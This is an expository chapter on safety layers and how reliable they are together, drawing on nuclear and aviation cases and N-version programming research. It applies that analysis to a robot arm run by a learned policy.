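A passive system relies on gravity, springs, natural circulation or a chemical reaction, so it needs little or no power. In a pressurised water reactor such as Sizewell B, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. If the electricity fails, the rods drop and stop the chain reaction, much as the springs in a robot's brakes clamp when the power goes off. Westinghouse designed its AP1000 reactor to remove heat for 72 hours without pumps or operator action.

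Passive systems avoid many common causes of failure, but they still depend on assumptions about operating conditions. Reactor 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had a condenser that could cool the core by natural circulation. Its control logic closed the valves when power was lost, a precaution the designers intended to seal the system if a pipe leaked. When the tsunami of March 2011 cut the power, this precaution helped shut off the cooling.

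### Design-basis accidents and risk analysis

Nuclear safety cases use two kinds of analysis. The first must show that the plant survives every accident on a fixed list, called the design basis, under pessimistic assumptions. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) defines the design basis as the worst-case challenges from the environment that the system must handle. This analysis therefore gives a worst-case guarantee for the listed accidents only, just as the proof that the parcel arm stops for people covers only those who move no faster than 1.6 metres a second.

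Somebody has to decide which faults belong in the design basis. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), a report by a British government study group, gives the threshold that the national inspectorate used. A fault was included if the designers expected it to occur more often than once in 100,000 years. The parcel arm's proof had no such threshold for how fast people might move.

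The second analysis, probabilistic risk assessment, covers accidents inside and outside the design basis. EDF Energy describes the method for the UK EPR, a newer reactor. A fault tree combines the failure probabilities of a safety system's parts to estimate how likely the system is to fail. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to which safety systems work. The core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all branches that end with a damaged core. International guidance sets a target of at most one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years for existing plants and one per 100,000 for new ones. With about 400 reactors in the world, the first target would allow about one such accident every 25 years.

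*A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA* (Hudson, 2024) reports that Sizewell B's designers also set a target of fewer than one uncontrolled release in a million years, defined as a dose above 100 millisieverts at the site fence. The first full analysis gave a higher frequency, so they looked for improvements. In one accident without power, sprays or fan coolers, the containment would eventually fail in 79% of cases and leak in the other 21%. If staff had a 90% chance of getting water into the building within a day, the containment would stay intact in 89% of cases. The operator therefore added the use of the fire sprays to its emergency instructions. It rejected a vent that would have released pressure through a filter, because the sprays already gave most of the benefit. The frequency of larger releases remained slightly above its target, and the operator had to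 argue that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

These percentages are less exact than they look. For the severe-accident part of the assessment, analysts chose about 1,000 probabilities from a scale of belief that ran from 0.0001 ("extremely unlikely") to 0.9999. Where the physics was poorly understood, these probabilities were expert judgements. They were still useful for comparing a fire spray with a vent, since both estimates used the same judgements, but a total close to the target is only weak evidence that the target was met.

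The worst-case analysis doesn't cover accidents outside the design basis, while a risk assessment leaves out whatever its analysts didn't imagine and can hide a serious weakness in an average. Hudson's history also shows that the answer can change with the evidence. After Fukushima, the operator added devices that remove hydrogen without power and connections for mobile pumps, and it is now developing the filtered vent it once rejected.

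### Sizewell B

Sizewell B was the first reactor in Britain to rely on software for its main protection system. The argument over that decision is relevant to learned policies because the engineers wanted the benefits of a complicated program, but nobody could show that such a program was reliable enough to protect the reactor alone.

The required reliability follows from the release target. Welbourne notes that some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the boilers, can occur up to ten times a year. To keep releases below one in a million years, the protection may fail at most once in 10 million of these demands:

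10 faults a year × 1/10,000,000 = 1 release in a million years.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) gives the same probability of failure on demand (pfd), 1 in 10 million, for the protection of Sizewell B as a whole. By the 3/n rule, showing through testing that a single system meets that level would take 30 million demands without a failure.

The designers divided the job between two systems. The primary system runs on computers and has about 100,000 lines of code. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that much of this code does more than shut down the reactor, such as testing the hardware and managing the redundant channels so that the system stays available. Littlewood and colleagues add that the program came with about as much configuration data again. Nobody thought it plausible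 to claim that such a large program had no faults, so its required pfd was no worse than 1 in 1,000.

The secondary system is hard-wired and uses no software. It does much less than the primary system, and might be simple enough for engineers to argue that it has no design faults. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own. If they failed independently, the secondary system would need a pfd of 1 in 10,000 to bring the pair to 1 in 10 million. Littlewood and Rushby's paper addresses whether the two probabilities can legitimately be multiplied.

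In a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (1989), the energy minister Michael Spicer said that the primary system would protect against all faults, and the secondary only against "the less unlikely faults". The arithmetic supports this division. For a fault that occurs once in 10,000 years, a single system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 already limits releases to one in 10 million years. The same reasoning could apply to the parcel station. The worker's 50,000 approaches a year need several layers, but one may be enough for an inspector who crawls under the belt once a decade.

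In January 1993 the British Computer Society criticised the plan, writing to the nuclear inspectorate that depending on every item in a 100,000-line program was "unsatisfactory". *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society saw gaps in the evidence that the program met its specification and suggested upgrading the hard-wired system. A manager at the operator, Nuclear Electric, replied that the overall safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly. The reply was fair but incomplete, because the case did depend on the hard-wired system working most of the times when the software failed.

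The inspectorate would not consent to the software's use without an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard's *Sizewell B*. Welbourne estimates that making that case took 250 person-years. That is about 400 lines of code per person-year, or fewer than two a day. Engineers reviewed the documents and the code, checked that the program installed in the computers matched the one the programmers had written, and ran it on randomly generated accidents. Nobody could check a VLA this way. At 400 parameters per person-year, a network with 3 billion parameters would take 7.5 million person-years, and the reviewers would learn little, because a single parameter has no meaning they could compare with a specification.

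France and Canada accepted computers in both protection systems. Welbourne reports that French reactors of the same period combined a main system, with a claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 1 in 10,000, with a second computer system at about 1 in 100 for the more frequent faults. At the Canadian plant in Darlington, two computer systems shut down the reactor by different physical means, each with a claimed pfd of about 1 in 10,000. The operators treated each pair as independent, which implies joint figures of 1 in a million for the French pair and 1 in 100 million for the Canadian pair. The Canadian regulator demanded extensive further evidence, including about 10,000 successful simulated shutdowns. By the 3/n rule, those tests support an upper bound of about 3 in 10,000 for one system, three times the claimed figure.

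Littlewood and colleagues argued that different programs can still share mistakes, so very high reliability figures that assume two software systems are completely independent "are not believable". They supported the British practice of claiming a chance of failure no lower than 1 in 100,000 for channels that run identical software, and thought that some plants would need a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired.

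The matter is still unsettled. Littlewood and Strigini complain that the protection system of the proposed UK EPR was required to have a probability of failure on demand of 1 in a billion, a hundred times stricter than at Sizewell B, although methods of demonstrating such reliability had not improved to match. Work for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) found that analysts lacked guidance on which failure figures to use for software in their risk assessments. The University of Bristol's *Reliability Limits of Programmable Protection Systems* describes a project to explore whether a reactor could ever rely on programmable protection alone.

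### One failure in a billion flight hours

Aircraft rules grade failures by their consequences. A catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing. It must be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as about one in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. The limit is about one in 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, the next grade down, and about one in 100,000 hours for a major failure, the grade below that.

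Regulators derived the strictest figure from the accident record of earlier airliners, which had about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems, or one in 10 million hours. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and shared the risk equally among them:

1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion hours for each.

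Bloomfield and Rushby describe the aim as making a failure so rare that nobody expects to see it in the whole life of all aircraft of one type. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, they fly 300 million hours in total, and the expected number of failures at the limit of one per billion flight hours is 0.3.

The ban on single failures is useful even when the calculated failure rate is acceptably low. Suppose an engineer calculates that a valve fails once in ten billion hours. If that failure alone can bring down the aircraft, the design still breaks the rule. This is sensible because the calculation could be wrong by a factor of 100, and a second, separate protection could prevent a crash even if the valve failed that often.

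Nobody calculates a failure rate for software. Instead, aviation guidance sets a level of rigour according to the worst consequence of a failure, and developers at the highest level have to trace every requirement, review the code and test its structure thoroughly. In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind paraphrase of the reasoning, regulators accept an insufficient method instead because nobody can prove the very low probability of failure that the rule demands. They admit that some readers called their paraphrase a caricature.

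Aviation's record is better than their objection suggests. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident to a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They trace the accidents that did occur to requirements that missed a hazard or dealt with it badly. However, the aviation industry achieved this record by writing explicit requirements and checking code against them, and a learned policy has no detailed specification for most of what it does.

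### Dissimilar computers, monitors and flight limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, so losing every computer could be catastrophic. Identical computers would protect against a broken chip but not against a software error they all share. Airbus therefore gave the A320 two kinds of computer for pitch and roll, with different processors and separately written software. Each computer has one channel that calculates the command and another that checks it. If the two disagree, the computer disconnects and another takes over. If every computer failed, the pilots could still steer for a while using mechanical links to the rudder and the tailplane.

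Littlewood and colleagues explain that where Boeing could not see and control how a supplier made a component for the 777, it used several different ones and compared their results by vote. These components included processors and compilers (programs that translate source code for the machine). Boeing also employed people with different backgrounds and training, since engineers who learned the same methods may make the same mistakes.

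Littlewood and Rushby report that the Airbus flight controls had been used in a massive amount of flying with apparently no critical failure where diversity was in place. This record is good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but it doesn't show how much of the success came from diversity and how much from careful programming. Experiments have shown that separately written programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

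Designers also pair complex functions with simple monitors. A monitor checks only that the output stays within safe limits, and triggers a recovery if it doesn't. Because it doesn't have to calculate the right answer a second time, it may be simple enough to analyse completely. Some pacemakers similarly have a basic hardware circuit behind the programmable one. Littlewood and Rushby point out that adding a second channel that can act on its own makes a system less likely to fail to act, but more likely to act without need.

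Flight-envelope protection resembles a safety filter with a human pilot in place of the policy. On an A320 in normal operation, a pilot who pulls the sidestick fully back gets the steepest climb the wings can safely sustain without stalling. The computers also limit the bank angle and the load on the structure. On Boeing's 777, the controls instead resist the pilot, who can override them with enough force. If the Airbus computers lose reliable data on speed or angle of attack, they switch to simpler rules with fewer limits. The pilots then have to keep the aircraft within the missing limits themselves, often when flying is already difficult.

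### Shutting down and staying in the air

A reactor's protection system can bring it to a safe state in seconds by stopping the chain reaction, but the reactor still needs cooling afterwards. The radioactive products in the fuel initially give off about 6% to 7% of the reactor's full power as heat. For a reactor of Sizewell B's size, that is more than 200 megawatts, and about 15 megawatts remain after a day. Shutdown and heat removal therefore need separate layers, and heat removal has to keep working for days or longer.

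An aircraft in flight can't shut down the way a reactor can. Every protective action has to be another way of flying, and something has to keep controlling the aircraft until it lands. False alarms are also more dangerous in aircraft. An unnecessary shutdown costs a power station money and puts some wear on the plant, so its designers can accept a few, but an unnecessary dive near the ground can kill everyone on board. Aircraft designers therefore have to treat each protective action as a possible hazard.

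The parcel arm is more like a reactor, while a walking humanoid is more like an aircraft. The arm can even remain hazardous after it stops, as a reactor does because of decay heat. If the arm stops while pressing the worker's hand against the belt, someone still has to free the hand.

### Ground-collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, is probably the clearest example of a backup controller in service. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014 and later to F-35s. It is designed to prevent a common type of fatal crash, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground after losing consciousness in a hard turn, becoming disoriented, or fixating on a target.

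The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled upright and pulled up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a margin. The pilot stays in control until the path is about to touch the margin. The system then carries out the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. This is the switching rule of the Simplex architecture, with an escape manoeuvre as the backup controller.

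By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 250 metres a second loses about 450 metres of height while it pulls out at 5 g, and each second of delay adds almost 180 metres to that loss. An early takeover would be safer for an unconscious pilot, but fighter pilots often fly low and dive steeply on purpose. If the system interrupted them, they would distrust it or turn it off, as a depot would with an overcautious safety filter.

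The designers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not impeding the pilot's work, and third to preventing collisions. Test flights showed how late an alert pilot would still choose to pull up, and the designers set the system to activate later than that, with a second or two to spare. A pilot who is awake will almost always act before the system does, and can also override it.

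By the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved more than ten F-16 pilots, according to published counts. In 2016, a student passed out during a turn at more than 8 g over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. Flight recordings document each save, and the system's role is unusually clear because an unconscious pilot would not have recovered in time. But the count alone doesn't give the system's probability of failure on demand (pfd), which also depends on the number of crashes it should have prevented but didn't. Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a filter for the parcel arm, because mountains don't move and engineers can map them in advance.

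### How layers have failed

When an earthquake struck Japan on 11 March 2011, the three operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. The earthquake cut off outside power, and the emergency diesel generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami of about 14 metres hit the plant, which was designed for one of less than 6 metres. The water flooded most of the generators, along with switchgear and batteries in low-lying rooms. With no lasting way to remove the decay heat, all three cores melted.

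Spare generators satisfied the single-failure criterion but gave too little protection against the flood, because they stood in similar places and many needed seawater for cooling. At reactor 6, an air-cooled generator on higher ground kept running and supplied reactors 5 and 6, which avoided damage. Its different location and cooling protected those two reactors better than more copies of the flooded equipment would have. The design basis was also wrong, and there had been warnings. In 2008 the operator's own staff calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company didn't act on this before the disaster.

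Boeing added a function called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) became too large. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

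A design with this weakness could pass because Boeing did not classify the failure as catastrophic, so the strict ban on single failures did not apply. Its assessment assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation within seconds and counter it. But the crews faced several alarms at once, and the function kept reactivating. Bloomfield and Rushby call the case typical but egregious, because the analysis did not address the likelihood and hazards of one faulty sensor. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, stays off if they disagree, activates only once per event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

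In October 2008, a Qantas A330 cruising near Learmonth, Western Australia, suddenly pitched down twice. More than 100 people were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. One of the three units that supply air data had been sending false spikes in the angle of attack. The flight computers filtered out such spikes by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but if a second spike was present exactly when that time ran out, it passed through the filter. The data then falsely indicated that the wing was close to stalling, so the envelope protection pushed the nose down.

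The aircraft had three sensors, several computers and dissimilar software, but the primary computers shared the algorithm that prepared the sensor data. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse design. Australian investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Before the accident, that record would have supported an upper bound of about one such event in 9 million hours, which was correct but did not reveal the fault. A parcel station with a separate safety filter, backup controller and stop could have the same weakness if all three received the worker's position from one camera program.

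**The A320 recall.** On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Mexico to New Jersey briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots, injuring several people. Four weeks later, Airbus announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one type of flight-control computer running a recent software version. About 6,000 aircraft needed a fix, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered operators to fix them before they carried passengers again. On most aircraft, mechanics could reinstall the earlier software in a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. Airlines finished nearly all the work within days.

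The A320's dissimilar computers work well when a faulty computer disconnects itself, but they offer less protection against one that briefly sends a wrong command before the checks catch it. The recall also shows the risk of changing a system with a good record, since the earlier version had not needed the correction. Airlines could return to that version because the manufacturer had kept it and knew which aircraft had the new one. A depot that updates its policy every month also needs to be able to return to a proven version.

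### Machine-learned components in 2026

In their published positions, nuclear and aviation regulators do not exclude machine learning, but they keep it out of the most critical roles or put conventional protection behind it. The engineering reason, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, is that assurance for critical systems depends largely on understanding how an implementation works in every circumstance, and this is seldom possible for learned behaviour. If engineers can get only weak assurance for one component, they have to compensate with another, such as a monitor, for which they can get strong assurance.

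British nuclear guidance on computer-based safety systems already sets limits that would apply to a neural network. By default, a system built on complex technology can claim a probability of failure on demand no better than about 1 in 10, and any better claim needs robust evidence. Even with such evidence, the guidance sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 for any computer-based safety system, on the grounds that current techniques cannot justify a better claim. In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published joint principles for artificial intelligence, which advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure and to limit them through the design of the surrounding system. An operator can more easily use a neural network to detect unusual vibrations in a pump, where a mistake means a wasted inspection, than to decide whether to shut down the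 reactor.

In a 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) favours starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It distinguishes systems that finish learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in flight. Engineers can test and freeze the first kind, but the second kind can change after approval and may then no longer behave as it did when the regulator assessed it.

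EASA has been more specific. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with consultation continuing into 2026. They build on earlier guidance for systems that assist people or work with them under human authority. In that guidance, EASA asks developers to state the conditions in which the system may operate, show that the training data cover them, and monitor whether the aircraft leaves those conditions. The guidance does not cover more autonomous systems or those that keep learning in service.

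Approval in aviation also depends on how the software is used. As Bloomfield and Rushby point out, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only for its function in a particular aircraft. A developer therefore can't have a neural network certified once and install it anywhere. A network that suggests a runway to a pilot, who can look at the runway and reject the suggestion, may need much less evidence than the same network connected to the controls.

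## How much protection several layers give together

An engineer who puts conventional protection behind a learned component still has to work out how reliable the two are together. Suppose two layers protect the worker at the parcel station, each with a pfd of 1 in 1,000. Either layer alone would allow 50 hazardous events a year. Multiplying the two pfds gives 1 in a million, or one event every twenty years.

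The multiplication is correct only if the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the other's chance of failing. If the second layer fails on exactly the same approaches as the first, the pair is no better than one layer. When each layer has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the pfd of the pair can be anything from zero to 1 in 1,000, so the depot cannot learn from testing the layers separately whether to expect no hazardous events a year or 50.

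*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes a case in which three programs vote on each output. Each program runs once a second and is wrong once in a million runs. If the programs fail independently, the chance that two are wrong together at least once in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

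Independence is often a reasonable assumption for hardware that wears out. Butler and Finelli accept it for components in separate enclosures, with separate power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding, but not for design errors, which come from human reasoning. Testing is also unlikely to show whether two programs fail independently. Suppose each fails every 100,000 hours on average, and both fail together every 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate about a thousand times too low.

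### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the most famous test of whether such versions fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately and produced 27 programs. Each had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

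Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of tests. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so expected if they had failed independently at the same rates. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. One program failed in 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed in all of them, whereas independent failures would have produced less than one joint failure for that pair on average. Some other pairs never failed together.

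Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Roughly half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of these shared mistakes.

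Having several versions still helped. The average program failed in 0.07% of tests, while a vote among three failed in 0.004%, about a seventeenth as often. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed in only about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this one small application, and they advised against relying on the method where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

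Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise with too little testing. They said their own, more disciplined projects had produced hardly any identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but had never tested whether failures coincided. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, as many had in Knight and Leveson's experiment. They also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so many of the algorithms that the programs had little room to differ.

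Another critic argued that a vote fails only if the faulty versions give the same wrong answer. That condition may matter for some computers, but not for the parcel arm's layers. If glare makes the camera layer fail and a programming error makes the scanner layer fail, the arm keeps moving even though the causes differ.

The strongest reply to the critics was a second experiment, in which a NASA-led team from four universities tested 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The team included one of the critics, John Kelly. Its report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out that redundant hardware succeeds because physical wear is independent, which is not necessarily true of design faults. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, finds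 clear evidence that diversity brings some gain but no agreement on how much. Cai, Lyu and Vouk write in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that researchers still debate the correlation of faults. Lyu was also one of the critics.

*Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have started experimenting again with writing many versions of a program, because large language models have made programs cheap to write. Versions written by these models may share even more mistakes than the students' programs did. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that the leading language models share much of their training data, so using different models in different layers makes the layers' failures only partly independent.

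### Why layers fail together

Layers that share no components or code can still fail together, because some situations are harder than others. A hand in a dark glove, half hidden by a black bag, is hard for almost any camera-based system to detect.

Littlewood and Miller put this into a formula in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Let θ_A(x) be the probability that a layer developed in the way A was developed fails in situation x, and define θ_B(x) in the same way. The pfd of each layer is the average of its θ over all situations. In any one situation, the chance that both fail is θ_A(x) × θ_B(x), and the average of this product is

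P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the two layers tend to do badly in the same situations and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. The simple product is correct only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose 1% of approaches are hard, and each layer fails in 10% of the hard ones and never otherwise. Each layer then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail with probability

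0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

which is a hundred times the 1 in a million that the product gives. Almost all of it comes from the covariance. The table varies how concentrated the failures are, while each layer keeps the same pfd of 1 in 1,000.

| Share of approaches that are hard | Each layer fails in | Both layers fail | Hazardous events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% of them | 1 in a million | 0.05 |
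| 10% | 1% of them | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 10% of them | 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 0.1% | all of them | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |

A third layer of the same kind would also help less than its pfd suggests. In the third row, it would fail in 10% of the approaches where the first two fail, so it would cut the number of hazardous events by a factor of ten rather than a thousand.

If developers build both layers by the same method, θ_A and θ_B are the same function. Their covariance is then a variance, which can't be negative, so on average the pair does no better than the simple product and usually does worse. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* adds that the shortfall grows with the variation in difficulty. Littlewood and Miller showed that using different methods makes joint failures less likely. At the parcel station, the camera layer might have trouble with 1% of approaches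 because of reflective jackets, and the scanner layer with a different 1% because of dust in the air. If jackets and dust occur independently, they coincide in one approach in 10,000. Both layers fail in 1% of those, so the joint failure rate is 1 in a million after all. If the dust is worst during the night shift, when everyone wears a reflective jacket, the rate is higher.

The formula explains the problem but is hard to apply, because nobody knows the covariance for a real pair of layers. The depot could measure joint failures directly, but that would take as many approaches as testing a single layer to the same standard.

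### Multiplying by the chance of a fault

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by describing the second layer differently. Layer A is complicated and will certainly fail sometimes, so engineers measure its pfd. Layer B is so simple that it may have no dangerous fault, in which case it is "perfect", meaning that it will never fail dangerously, however long it is in use. Engineers can't be certain that B is perfect, so they estimate the probability that it isn't.

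Either layer can stop the arm. If A works, there is no hazardous event, and if B is perfect, there is none either. A hazardous event therefore requires that A fails and B is imperfect:

P(both layers fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).

The two sides may differ because an imperfect B could still work on this particular approach. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals

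P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).

Whether B has a fault was settled when its developers finished it. The answer is the same for every approach, so it carries no information about whether the next approach will be one on which A fails. The first factor is therefore simply P(A fails), which gives

P(both layers fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) use two urns to explain why A's failure on a demand is independent of B's being imperfect, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. One urn contains every demand that could arise, with a black ball for each demand on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's developers could have written, with a black ball for each imperfect one. Drawing a program from the second urn doesn't affect which demand is drawn from the first. If a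 pfd is used for each layer instead, both layers face the same demand, so a hard demand makes both failures more likely.

The product combines an average-case measurement of A with the probability that a worst-case claim about B is false. If the probability that B is imperfect is 1 in 100, the engineers are 99% sure that B never fails, which is different from expecting it to fail on one approach in a hundred. A mathematical proof can support that belief but doesn't establish it alone, because B can match its specification exactly and still be dangerous if the specification is wrong.

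### Doubts that affect both layers

The derivation treats the two probabilities as known, but they are estimates, and one discovery can change both. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood how people reach into the station, the assessors will wonder whether B's developers made the same mistake.

Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability of a problem common to both layers, such as a wrong safety requirement or a shared sensor that doesn't work. They assume that such a problem makes both layers fail on every demand. The bound becomes

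P(both layers fail) ≤ C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).

They suggest a cautious value of 1 in 100,000 for C, in line with the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for common-cause failures. For B, they consider a probability of imperfection between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, depending on how thoroughly engineers have analysed B. They admit that nobody has much experience estimating such probabilities.

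Later work has tried to relax these assumptions. Littlewood and Povyakalo found that assessors can multiply the claimed bounds and add their doubts, however their doubts about A and B are related. Suppose assessors are 95% sure that A's pfd is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000. They can then be at least 85% sure that the pair's pfd is below 1 in 100 million, though this leaves up to 15% doubt, which is a lot for such a strong claim.

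Another difficulty is that testing may do little to show that B is perfect. Zhao and colleagues report that under their most cautious assumptions, even an endless series of successful tests would not raise confidence in perfection, because a program with a tiny pfd would pass them too. They therefore require only that B be "quasi-perfect", with a pfd below some very small number ε. If p_A is A's pfd and p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound without common causes is

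P(both layers fail) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

For a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failure in its lifetime. The parcel arm makes a million approaches in twenty years, so it would need an ε of 1 in 100 million for the same confidence. With the reactor's ε, this term alone would allow almost five hazardous events a year.

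### The parcel arm with two layers

Let A be the learned policy, which in tests fails to slow the arm on 1 in 1,000 approaches. Let B be a laser scanner with a short, carefully verified program that stops the arm when somebody comes too close, and let the probability that B is imperfect be 1 in 100. With C at 1 in 100,000, these are the values in Littlewood and Rushby's own worked example. They give

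1/100,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 2 in 100,000,

or at most one hazardous event a year on average. The table shows what improvements would achieve.

| Change | Bound | Hazardous events a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 100,000 | 1 |
| B ten times less likely to be imperfect | 1.1 in 100,000 | 0.55 |
| B certainly perfect | 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 |
| B and C both ten times better | 2 in a million | 0.1 |

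Once B is ten times better, C makes up more than 90% of the bound, so any further money is better spent on separating the layers than on improving either one.

An average of one event a year can also be misleading. Half of it comes from the product of A and B, which combines a 99% chance of no events with a 1% chance of up to 50 a year. A single depot will probably have none of these events. But a company that installs the same B at a thousand stations will have the same outcome at all of them, with a 1% chance of up to 50,000 hazardous events a year.

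The calculation leaves out worn-out parts, but these add little to the bound. At the upper limit for performance level d, a scanner has one dangerous failure in a million hours. If technicians check it only once a year, it will be out of action for about 1 approach in 1,000 on average. A stuck relay doesn't make an approach harder for the policy, so an engineer can multiply the scanner's outage rate by the policy's failure rate, which adds about 1 in a million to the bound.

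### Shared cameras, power and models

A C of 1 in 100,000 is hard to achieve if both layers use the same camera. Approaches occur throughout the shift, so to meet that figure the camera could be blind for only about 0.3 seconds in every eight hours. If low sun dazzled it for one minute every ten shifts, neither layer would work during about ten approaches a year. A separate scanner avoids this problem, although a hand behind a carton may be hidden from both devices.

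A shared power supply matters less if losing power engages the brakes, because the failure then stops the arm. Low or fluctuating voltage is more dangerous, since it could make the scanner and the safety controller malfunction while the motors keep running. Layers can also fail together because they use the same faulty calibration file, because a technician made the same mistake on each, or because they rely on a hazard analysis that left out children.

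If several layers use the same language model, one misleading instruction can defeat them all. To partly separate the layers, Bensalem and colleagues propose that the layer limiting the robot's motion use a physical model that shares no parameters with the language model.

Their three layers don't back each other up, however. One checks a robot's plan against its instructions and rules, another checks that the robot may operate in its surroundings, and the last checks its motion. The robot is unsafe if any layer fails, so the probability that it is unsafe is at most the sum of the layers' failure probabilities. If each layer works 99.9% of the time, the robot is safe at least 99.7% of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Overlapping failures even help in this design, because the robot is then unsafe less often, whereas they are the main danger when two layers can each stop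 the parcel arm. The number of layers is therefore of little use without knowing which hazards each layer covers alone.

### The 2018 Uber crash

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Three layers might have prevented the crash: the software, the emergency braking Volvo had built into the car, and the human operator behind the wheel.

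The car's sensors detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, so that the two would not interfere with each other. The operator was looking at a phone.

Uber had switched off one of the three layers, so that layer's pfd was 1. The operator's attention also depended on the software, because people who watch a car drive itself well for hours tend to stop paying attention. Assigning each layer a pfd of 1 in 100 and multiplying them would have given a combined figure of 1 in a million, which is too low. Both weaknesses came from the way Uber ran its tests, and inspecting each layer separately would not have revealed them.

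### False stops

Uber's software also waited one second before it would brake hard for an imminent collision, a delay meant to reduce false alarms. Each added layer brings its own false alarms. Suppose each layer at the parcel station stops the arm needlessly once an hour, and each stop lasts 30 seconds. One layer then stops the arm for four minutes of an eight-hour shift, and five layers stop it for twenty. If somebody switches a layer off because of these stops, the calculated pfd no longer applies.

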